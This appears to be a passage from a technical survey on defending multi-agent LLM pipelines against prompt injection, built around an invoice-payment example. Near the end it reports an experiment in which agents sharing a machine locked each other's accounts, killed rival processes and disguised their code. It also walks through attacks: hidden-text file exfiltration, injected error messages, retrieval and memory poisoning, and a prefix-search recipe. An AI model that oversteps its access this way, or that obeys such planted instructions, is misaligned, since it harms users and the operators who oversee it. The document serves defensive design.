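FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, drop that assumption. Their example is a mail tool whose code always sends a message that the model writes. One version's description gives the model a fixed template, while another's tells it to include a password from its context. The code is identical, so a review of the code can't tell them apart. PACE therefore makes its decision just before each call runs:

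1. It freezes the call's arguments and adds them to a graph that records how data has moved during the task.
2. A path check looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect of this call. If there is one, the check proposes the cheapest way to cut it, which in practice is nearly always to block the call.
3. An effect check lists what the call would do and compares this with a capability that the software derived from the user's own request. The capability limits the resource, the arguments, the budget and the time, and no text from a model can widen it.
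4. PACE carries out the decision and records what happened for the next call.

In the certified design, a call must pass both checks, and Li and colleagues prove that this leaves no route in the graph from the untrusted data to the unsafe effect. The configuration they tested is looser. If the path check blocks a call but the effect check approves it, the call goes ahead. Some low-impact calls go ahead without full authority, and the software may apply a prepared repair to a call without rechecking the result. The proof therefore doesn't cover calls that the tested system allowed under these exceptions.

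An ablation, in which Li and colleagues switched parts of PACE on and off, suggests why they loosened it. It used a Qwen model and included AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks:

| Checks in use | Attack success, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
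| Full tested configuration | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

On AgentDyn, the path check flagged 5,842 of 6,647 calls for intervention. The certified design never restores a blocked call, so it would probably be too strict for most work. On AgentDojo, the effect check did as well against attacks as the full system, and Li and colleagues attribute most of PACE's security to it. Because the effect check mainly limits an agent's powers, PACE's good results are better evidence for narrow permissions than for tracking where data came from.

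Even so, the success rate of AgentDojo's most effective group of attacks fell from 48% to 0% with the Qwen model, from 99.8% to 5.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 100% to 8.1% with gpt-5.6-luna. Utility fell by at most three points across eight full benchmarks, although the AgentDyn column above shows that it can fall much further on a different selection of tasks.

For the invoice pipeline, the certified design would presumably block every payment, since the amount always has a route from the PDF to the payment tool. The tested configuration would allow any payment within the budget to an approved account, which is roughly what the Cedar rule for `schedule_payment` already does.

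Li and colleagues also tested FIDES on WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, and found that attacks succeeded 24% to 40% of the time, more often than against the undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the FIDES paper, report no successful attacks on WASP with PRUDENTIA and say that FIDES does about as well. Each team got better results for its own system. A defence that makes attacks succeed more often has probably been connected wrongly, for example with page text that lacks an untrusted label.

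### The catalogue of design patterns

Most builders will want a simpler arrangement than PACE, and a 2025 catalogue by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and others describes six. According to Willison's summary, all six share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions".

| Pattern | How it works | Use in the invoice pipeline |
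|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent chooses an action but never sees the result | None, since the pipeline has to read invoices |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of calls before it reads anything untrusted | Good, since every invoice needs the same calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate sub-agent reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Sorting invoices from other mail |
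| Dual model | A quarantined model reads the text and a privileged model handles only variable names | Extracting the amount |
| Code then execute | A privileged model writes a program that fixes the calls and how data passes between them | Possible, but more than a fixed routine needs |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Little, since nobody types into the pipeline |

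Plan-then-execute prevents untrusted text from changing which tool calls an agent makes, but not what those calls contain. In the catalogue's example, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to his boss. A poisoned calendar entry can corrupt the email but can't change who receives it.

The invoice pipeline could go further and use a short program as its planner instead of a model, because the steps never change. The program would call the intake agent, look up the vendor record and schedule the payment. No injection could make the program do anything else. Using a model as the planner is worth the risk only when the tasks vary.

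CaMeL is the catalogue's example of code-then-execute. Its program fixes where each value goes, and the software tracks untrusted values through it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Li and colleagues found much less favourable results on AgentDojo, with attack success rates of 0.3%, 28% and 36% on their three models and utility between 35% and 60%.

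### Objections and replies

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on what the tools return. It does for 5% of workspace tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Costa and colleagues argue that restricted formats can handle some of these tasks, since the planner often needs only a yes or no. For the rest, the usual proposal is to have a person endorse the text or the action, but Narisetty and colleagues object that attackers can deceive that person. They call these tasks the deepest open problem in the area because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made safe.

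Restricted formats also need strict limits, because even a short name can carry a malicious instruction. The catalogue suggests showing a coding agent outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe. His example, `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, fits the limit and refers to a command that deletes files.

Policies rely on the label attached to the data, so a wrong label undermines every later decision. A user may paste an attacker's text into a request, which makes it trusted. A missing label is just as bad if the software defaults to "trusted", as Narisetty and colleagues report the deployed form of FIDES does. Prompt Flow Integrity defaults to untrusted, which is safer but produces more alerts. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection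 in it. They add that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee, and an attacker would then only have to fool the classifier.

Side channels let someone learn a secret from what a system does instead of from what it sends. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for a given sequence of calls, the effects an outsider can see don't depend on the secret data, but the choice of sequence still can. For example, a supplier who sends invoices for different amounts and notices which ones get paid can estimate how much is left in the daily budget, although no message contains that figure. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger.

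A stronger property, noninterference, would close such channels. Costa and colleagues rejected it because once an agent had read anything secret, the property would in effect forbid the agent from doing anything an outsider could see. Their compromise seems right for paying invoices, where the leak is a rough figure, but it would be a poor choice for a short password or a yes-or-no secret, such as whether a merger is going ahead.

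These defences mostly don't cover harmful text that triggers no action. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent recommend a particular hotel. Costa and colleagues didn't count this as a successful injection, since it changed no tool calls and leaked nothing. They point out that the text keeps its untrusted label, which an interface could show to the reader. Prompt Flow Integrity raises an alert if outside data is about to appear in the final answer. The invoice pipeline can avoid the problem by compiling its summary from payment records, but an agent that summarises web pages cannot.

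### Labels that cross between vendors

In FIDES, one program holds the variables, the labels and the policy. The invoice pipeline's agents come from several vendors and may run on the vendors' own servers. When the intake agent returns its answer to the planner, the label has to travel with the message. FIDES already attaches labels to structured data through an extra field, and a message between vendors could do the same:

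```
{
  "amount": 4200.00,
  "account": "XX-9902",
  "metadata": {
    "integrity": "untrusted",
    "sources": ["invoice-381.pdf"],
    "readers": ["finance"]
  }
}
```

The receiver then has to decide whether to believe the label. If the intake model wrote it, an injected instruction could have changed "untrusted" to "trusted", so ordinary code has to attach the label. A signature can prove whose code attached it, but not that the vendor labels data correctly or means the same thing by "trusted" as the company does. For example, a vendor may trust its own web index while the company regards all web pages as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail at boundaries like these, and found that every system they surveyed under-specified how labels are assigned.

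A label can also disappear in transit. If the next vendor's model rewrites the message and omits the extra field, the receiver gets what looks like an ordinary amount and account number. Comparing the text with earlier messages recovers only some of what was lost. PACE detects copies of a protected value in common encodings, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments.

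The company can avoid depending on its vendors' labels by assigning its own. Its software would label each answer with the join of the labels on everything it had sent to that agent and everything else the agent could have read. An answer from an agent that can browse the web would always be untrusted, whatever label the vendor gave it. A vendor's label could lower the trust level the company assigned, but never raise it, and a missing label would count as untrusted.

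Using agents from several vendors also affects confidentiality. FIDES treats the model as trusted and doesn't count a query to it as disclosure, but sending a contract to a vendor's agent discloses it to whoever runs that agent. The vendor therefore has to be on the contract's list of readers, and the software has to check that the flow is permitted before every model query as well as every tool call. The FIDES design allows for checks before model queries, although Costa and colleagues didn't use them in their tests.

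The safest arrangement is for the company to store the extracted fields itself, give each vendor's agent only variable names, and fill in the values at its own enforcement point when a tool call arrives. The planner's vendor never sees an invoice and handles no labels that it could lose. The intake agent still has to read the PDF, so everything it returns stays untrusted. Its vendor can supply the amount for a payment but cannot authorise the payment.

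## Separating agents, tools and networks

Labels and policies only control traffic that passes through a checkpoint. If a malformed PDF exploits a bug in the text extractor, an attacker may be able to run code on the intake agent's machine. That code can ignore every label, search the disk for the payments agent's key and open its own connection to the internet. Microsegmentation limits how far the attacker can get. In a data centre, it mostly means controlling which servers may connect to each other. In a pipeline of agents, an attack can also spread through a shared key or a shared block of text, so these need to be separated as well as the network connections.

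### Four separations

| What to separate | What enforces it | Attack step it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and machines | The operating system, or the software that runs virtual machines | Code hidden in a PDF reads the payments agent's files |
| Network destinations | A firewall or proxy outside the agent's machine | The intake agent's machine uploads the mailbox to the attacker's server |
| Credentials | The authorization server, and each tool when it checks a token | A hijacked intake agent calls `schedule_payment` |
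| Model contexts | The code that assembles each model's input | Text in one supplier's invoice changes what a model reports about another's |

The usual way to separate processes is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can use only the files and functions its operator allows. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, is generally harder to escape than a sandbox that shares the host's operating system. The intake agent is the best candidate for a virtual machine because it opens files from strangers. If it also starts from a clean copy for each invoice, malware from one invoice can't remain when it opens the next. But a sandbox doesn't restrict the text that the agent returns to the planner, because the agent is permitted to send it.

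The firewall should block every outgoing connection except those to a short list of destinations, called an allowlist. It has to run outside the agent's machine, since an attacker who controls the machine could change any rule stored on it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that a tool can also leak data by loading an image or by giving the user a link to click. The earlier rule that `send_email` may write only to the finance department doesn't prevent this. Hidden text could make the reporting agent include an image whose web address contains a contract price. The clerk's mail program would then fetch the image and send the price to the attacker, even though the email went to the right person. Sending plain text without web addresses closes this gap. The company should also test its network rules from inside the sandbox, because an environment can be less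 isolated than its operators think, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*.

The invoice pipeline already gives each agent its own credentials, which ordinary code holds and attaches to calls. If an agent can run commands, that code should run in a proxy outside the sandbox, so that the sandbox contains no keys for an attacker to steal.

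Separating contexts is the least familiar of the four to a network engineer. If an agent reads 20 invoices in one conversation, the supplier who wrote one can influence how the model reads the other 19. Using a fresh context for each invoice prevents this but requires repeating the standing instructions 20 times.

None of the four can replace another. Even if the company ran its five components on separate locked-down virtual machines, each with its own key, the false account number would still reach the payments agent, because the planner would deliver it in a permitted message.

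### Where to draw the boundaries

A widely used rule is that no single segment should combine untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out or change something. It grew out of what Willison named the lethal trifecta in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. One of his examples is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed the private data. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

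Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened the idea in October of that year. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally

A session counts as new only if it starts with a fresh context. An agent that needs all three in one session must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

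Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Removing any one of the three properties stops the attack. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with nothing worth stealing. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft. An agent may also change its properties partway through a session. For example, it can browse the internet and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That loss must be permanent, because the untrusted text stays in the agent's context.

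Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of changing state, since the trifecta covered only data theft. But commenting as simonw on *New prompt injection papers*, he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (the power to change things) as safe, when the two can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads invoices and schedules payments can pay a thief without access to private data. Meta's B does include "sensitive systems", so a careful reader would count the payment system and find all three properties. A pipeline that moves money is better off barring any model that reads outside text from controlling a consequential tool. This rule is stricter and doesn't depend on how anyone interprets B.

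Meta also admits that its rule is poorly suited to cases where an agent works in the background and human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The invoice pipeline fits that description fairly well.

### When segments exchange free text

The original invoice pipeline passes the Rule of Two if the assessment covers only each agent's own tools and the data they return, but fails if the assessment also includes messages between agents.

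| Component | From its own tools | With messages from other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | A, B | A, B |
| Retrieval agent | A, B | A, B |
| Planner | None | A, B |
| Payments agent | B, C | A, B, C |
| Reporting agent | C | A, B, C |

An agent's messages can pass both untrusted text and private data to the agent that receives them. The planner receives both this way and passes them on to the two agents that can act. Splitting an agent in two therefore achieves little if the halves can still message each other freely.

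Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how instructions on a poisoned web page led the main agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. That agent then used a second one, which controlled a browser, to send them out by visiting a malicious site.

Limiting which agents may message each other isn't enough either. Paul and Nandy define an agent's trust boundary as the set of agents that may send it messages, but every agent's set includes the planner. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) comes closer to what a builder needs. It proposes that an agent's message should be a bounded contribution, not an unverified control signal for other agents. Restricted answers, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, meet that standard reasonably well.

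The Rule of Two holds between segments only if they exchange restricted values or if something checks the free text that passes between them.

### IsolateGPT

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for assistants that run apps from many outside developers, and it checks every message between them. Each app runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's requests, and spokes can reach one another only through the hub. Ordinary programs called operators carry all the messages, so nothing written in a message can change how they handle it.

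Suppose the user wants to email a file from a cloud drive:

1. The hub's planner, a model, reads the user's request and the app descriptions, and lists the apps that the task should need. It does this before any app runs.
2. The email app's model works out that it needs a file. Its operator asks the hub for that function.
3. The hub sends back the format that a request must have and the format of the answer.
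4. The email app's operator submits a request in that format. The operators drop malformed requests.
5. The hub asks the user for permission and passes the request on. If the hub's own plan didn't include this exchange, the permission window contains a warning.
6. The answer returns by the same route, with the user's permission.

Operators may be able to check dates, whole numbers and web addresses automatically. A person needs to check free text, because Wu and colleagues found no foolproof way to detect malicious instructions in it. Users can grant standing permissions to avoid being asked repeatedly.

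In one demonstration, a malicious ride-hailing app got a shared model to add 10 dollars to a competitor's fare. Under IsolateGPT, the fares did not change because the instruction never reached the competitor's model. A separate model still had to read both answers to compare them, so that step relied on message screening.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks, with GPT-4 as the model. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission window, and every window showed a warning. No people took part, so it is unknown how many of the 7.6% would have succeeded. A user who always clicks "allow" would presumably let most of them through.

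The assistant performed equally well with and without isolation. Isolation added less than 30% to the response time for about three quarters of queries, but tasks that used several apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30. Running costs rose by 85% on a sample of the queries. Much of the delay came from starting each spoke from scratch and from planning twice, first in the hub and again in the spoke. A system in regular use could avoid some of this delay.

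IsolateGPT is designed to stop an attack from spreading between apps, not to prevent one inside a single app. In the invoice pipeline, a request from the intake agent for the contracts would be outside the hub's plan and raise a warning. The attack's false account number would raise no warning, because under the plan the intake agent supplies an account number, and this one has the right format.

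### Website origins in Chrome

Browsers kept websites separate long before agents existed. Chrome prevents a page from reading data that belongs to another origin, which is roughly a website's protocol and address. An agent working in a user's browser could undo that separation, since it can read a bank statement in one tab and type it into a forum in the next.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, Google's design for limiting which sites an agent can use. For each task, the browser keeps a list of read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. When the planning model tries to add an origin, a separate gating function that is never exposed to web content decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The browser doesn't show the model content from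 unlisted origins, even if that content, such as an advert, is embedded in a listed page. It also restricts web addresses the model generates to known public ones, since a made-up address could leak private data.

Separate lists for reading and writing are more precise than a plain allowlist, and a pipeline could copy this design. The intake agent, for instance, needs to read from the mail server but not write to it.

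The lists limit leaks but don't rule them out. If a task needs both the user's mailbox and a shop where the agent can type, instructions injected into a product review could still make the agent copy a private email into the shop's contact form, because both sites are on the lists and both pages are in the same model context. Parker gives no attack success rates, and the first version of the feature tracked only the read-writable list, so there is little evidence for the full design.

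### The invoice pipeline in segments

The planner model should be removed because it connects every agent to every other. The short program suggested earlier replaces it, calling the agents and accepting only restricted values from them. Programs also schedule the payments and write the summaries.

| Segment | What runs there | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Intake agent, with a new sandbox and context for each invoice | One email and its PDF | Return an amount and an invoice number |
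| Contracts | Retrieval agent | One supplier's contracts | Choose a contract from that supplier's list |
| Payment | A program | The returned values, the vendor record and the contract limit on file | Call `schedule_payment` |
| Reporting | A program | The payment system's records | Email a plain-text summary to finance |

No segment has all three of Meta's properties. The reading and contracts segments have A and B, and the payment and reporting segments have B and C. The payment and reporting segments do receive values that came from outside, but no model in those segments reads them as text.

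In the original pipeline, text from the PDF can reach a payment or an email by ten paths, all of which can carry free text. Each message has to go through the planner, and no other agent appears twice on a path. From the planner, the text can go straight to the payments agent or pass first through the retrieval agent, the reporting agent, or both in either order. That makes five paths to a payment, and by the same reasoning there are five to an email.

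In the redrawn pipeline, two routes remain and neither carries free text. The amount and invoice number go from the PDF through the intake agent to the payment program, and the same two values later appear in the summary. The program can require the invoice number to be at most 20 letters and digits. The PDF never reaches the retrieval agent, because the program identifies the supplier from the authenticated email address. A malicious clause in a contract could make the retrieval agent choose the wrong contract, but the payment would still go to the supplier's account on file and stay within the company's set limit.

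An inflated amount up to that limit can still get through. The new layout also handles unusual cases badly. For example, the intake agent has no field for a supplier's offer to accept payment in two instalments, so a person has to deal with it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in its tests of eight defences. Some of those that control execution refused complex tasks too early to be useful, and some cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent.

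### How separation fails

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. By default, the virtual machine allows outgoing web traffic only to listed domains, partly to stop injected instructions from sending data out (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed a way around this in January 2026, two days after the product's preview release. A user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files, then uploaded a Word document with instructions hidden in tiny white text. Claude followed the instructions and, without needing anyone's approval, uploaded a file to Anthropic's own service, which the virtual machine allowed. The upload used the attacker's key, so the file went to the attacker's account.

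The demonstration used a small model, Claude Haiku, but PromptArmor also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in another test. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the flaw's discovery to October 2025, before Cowork existed. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and responded by updating the virtual machine.

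The allowlist included a domain where thousands of customers have accounts, and the attacker was one of them. Cloud storage and code hosting have the same weakness. So does the reading segment of the invoice pipeline, because the intake agent has to reach its model's vendor. The company can route those calls through a proxy that replaces any key in the request with the company's own. The proxy should also allow only requests for model output and block file uploads.

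An attack can also arrive through a connection that the work requires. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied coding agents that test their work against a service run by another team. The attacker controls that service and puts instructions in its error messages, for instance that the agent must install a certain package before it retries. The service is allowed to report its own errors but not to change anything on the agent's machine, so the attacker gets the agent to make the change. Across ten attacks, five models and four programming languages, 2,845 of 3,000 attempts succeeded (94.8%). Attacks succeeded less often against two commercial products, but still worked 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code.

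Fu and colleagues then took three of the attacks and varied only where the agent came across the text, without changing a word of it:

| Where the instruction appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message in reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A test that plants instructions only in documents could make a pipeline look much safer than it is. Warning the agents that error messages might be malicious left attack success at 66.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and 94.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A strict list of forbidden operations reduced attack success to 11.3% and 6.0%, but the agents then completed only 20.7% and 60.7% of similar legitimate requests. In another test, the first agent wrote the instruction into a new test file, and a fresh agent that ran the file obeyed it and wrote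 another. This continued for all five hops the researchers tried, although the agents shared only the files.

The victims in these tests ran on separate machines from the attacker's service, at least in the sense that it couldn't access their files. But they had a command line, credentials and network access, and nobody approved their actions. Keeping the credentials outside the sandbox and restricting outgoing connections would probably have stopped several of the ten attacks, though Fu and colleagues didn't test this. The models were also not the newest. In the original invoice pipeline, the equivalent attack would be a reply from `schedule_payment` saying that the supplier's account had closed and giving a new one. In the redrawn version, the payment program recognises only a fixed set of error codes and sets anything else aside for a person to review.

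Running agents on separate machines also gives little protection if they can all write to the same place. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with no attacker. Three copies of a model, each on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite a program on a fourth machine that all three could change. Each had to use a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. The agents soon assumed sabotage and retaliated. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

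The outcome depended heavily on the model. Across 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so the more capable models weren't always gentler.

At least some of these agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, so the three separate machines protected only what was on them. Separate credentials would have prevented the lockouts. Each agent could have worked on its own copy of the program, with one gatekeeper to decide which version went live. In the invoice pipeline, the vendor record and the list of scheduled payments correspond to the shared machine. Only the payment program can add to the list, and no segment can edit the vendor record.

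## Controlling what retrieval and memory bring in

The redrawn invoice pipeline still reads suppliers' text from two stores, the contracts and the vendor records. A poisoned clause in a stored contract can affect the pipeline every time a search returns it, whereas a poisoned PDF has only one chance to work, on the day it arrives.

### How a search picks its passages

Most retrieval systems use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system splits each document into passages and computes their vectors in advance. When a query *q* arrives, it scores every passage *d* by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

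`score(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)`

The system then copies the highest-scoring passages, often five, into the model's context. The score depends only on the wording, so a stranger's passage can score as high as one from the company's lawyers.

An attacker who can add a document needs it to rank high for a chosen question and to change the model's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, wrote one half of the text for each purpose. The easiest way to rank high is to start with the question itself, as in "What is Acme's hourly rate? Acme's hourly rate is 120 euros." They added five such texts per question, enough to fill all five places in the context, to a store of 2.7 million genuine ones. The attack succeeded on 97% of questions from a standard set.

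Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents that look up past cases as examples to follow. They searched for a short trigger phrase that moves any query containing it to an otherwise empty region of the vector space, and stored a few malicious examples there. Queries without the trigger worked almost as well as before. The attack used 20 poisoned entries in a store of about 23,000 for a driving agent, 4 in about 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and 2 in about 700 for a medical-records agent. On average, searches with the trigger returned only poisoned examples 81.2% of the time, and the attacker achieved the final goal 62.6% of the time.

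The victim's own query has to contain the trigger. In the original invoice pipeline, a supplier could get it there by putting it in the description of the goods, because the planner writes the contract search after reading the invoice. The redrawn pipeline prevents this because nothing from the PDF reaches the retrieval agent.

### Retrieval attacks in 2026

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that an injected instruction with no special preparation never reached the top five for natural queries in any of 11 test collections. Many earlier studies had skipped this step by placing the malicious text directly in the model's context. But the obstacle turned out to be cheap to remove. Their attack puts a short prefix in front of the instruction, and finds the prefix like this:

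1. Draw 5,000 random prefixes of ten tokens.
2. Ask the embedding model how close each one brings the text to the target query.
3. Keep the best 20% and make their tokens more likely in the next draw.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds.

The attack costs about 21 cents per query at OpenAI's prices. A single planted text reached the top five results almost every time in most of the collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the two hardest ones, where the prefix had to be longer. In about 80% of trials with several agents running on GPT-4o, one poisoned email got them to send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to servers.

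The attack's success depended more on how closely the genuine passages matched the query than on the size of the collection, which made no visible difference. In one collection, the fifth-best genuine passage had a similarity of about 0.75 where the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 where it failed. Knowing which embedding model the victim uses also helps the attacker. A prefix built for one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, but prefixes built for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

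An invoice pipeline is an easy target by these measures because it runs nearly the same query for every invoice, and its store holds few passages about any one supplier's payment terms.

Other attacks contain neither strange prefixes nor instructions. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question. Each document acknowledged the correct answer, described invented events that had made it obsolete, and named several authorities that supposedly accepted a new answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had already used a simpler version of this idea. Lu and colleagues report success rates from 61% to 91%, but their tests favored the attacker. They targeted small open models, and the collection with the highest success rates contained 100 poisoned documents and only about 120 genuine passages.

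The technique is more worrying than those figures because genuine contract amendments have the same form. A letter saying that the 80-euro rate in clause 4 no longer applies and that both parties have agreed on 120 euros could be fraudulent or routine, and a filter can't tell which from the wording.

### How a stranger's text becomes a trusted note

Many agents keep notes between sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preference about where to forward outgoing invoices. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the false preference when the session ends and load it into later sessions alongside the user's real preferences. By then the email is gone, along with the evidence that an outsider wrote it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares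 this stage to how malware persists on a computer.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which text gets into memory:

- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything relevant, and the text looks relevant.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and a model summarises what happened.
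- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker added.

They tested six kinds of attack on OpenClaw and Hermes, two agents with long-term memory, and ran both on the same model. In the table, "stored" is the share of attacks that got into memory, and "followed" is the share of those that influenced a later session.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed |
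|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Extra step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

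Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to call a search tool to read its memory. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much each design choice contributes.

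Detectors built for prompt injection missed many of these attacks. Dash and colleagues tried four, and the best caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns but only 42% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting that detector to memory attacks didn't help.

How often false memories are stored also depends heavily on the model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to plant false memories about a user, testing six models current in spring 2026. When the memory was meant to change what an agent did and the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored it 91.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 6.5%. But once such a memory was in the context for a related task, all six models, including Claude, acted on it in at least 60% of tests. Warnings in the system prompt helped unevenly. For memories about the user's preferences and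 beliefs, the best-optimised warning cut Kimi K2.6's storage rate to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it to 64.6%.

An attacker may be able to poison an agent's memory without supplying a document. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), an attack called MINJA used only ordinary queries to plant records that an agent later retrieved for a victim. It got its records stored 98.2% of the time and succeeded 76.8% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that these tests mostly used idealised settings.

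Yang and colleagues tested the effects of poison over longer periods by adding it to one tool result in an agent's first session, then letting the agent continue its normal work. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they repeated the test with five different memory systems. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. The range was 30% to 71% when a model had tuned the poison to each system. It was 0% to 45% in a test made harder for the attacker by starting with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory.

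### Summaries that pass for the user's words

A long session can obscure which text came from the user and which came from a tool, even if the agent has no separate memory. When a conversation nears the limit of the model's context, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, replaces messages labelled as coming from the user or a tool with one summary that mixes text from both.

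Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, show how context compaction undermines Progent, the system described earlier that drafts an agent's permissions from the user's request. Progent treats the latest user message as the request, but the coding agents Claude Code and Codex insert the compaction summary as a user message. They did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. Progent then drafts permissions from text that may quote an attacker. The researchers had Progent draft a new policy for each request because agents completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions that way, compared with 7 when the policy was fixed at the start.

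One of their tests resembles the invoice attack:

1. The user gives the landlord's bank account and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, lists a different account as plain data and contains no instruction.
3. The software compacts the session, and the summary includes both accounts.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent, and Progent drafts a policy.

Policies drafted from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. When a stronger model drafted the policies, 59% still allowed it. Policies drafted from the user's own messages never did. In a follow-up test, an agent working from the summary and the policy drafted from it made the payment in 33 of 80 sessions.

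Better summaries wouldn't solve this. Two newer models flagged the attacker's injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, but they rarely flagged a bare account number, since a genuine notice contains one too. Fei and colleagues prove a general limit for any system that judges by the text alone:

`p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)`

Here *p_L* is the chance that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p_A* is the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. *TV* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they look the same and 1 if a reader could always tell them apart. If the attacker imitates legitimate records perfectly, the system will accept forged ones just as often.

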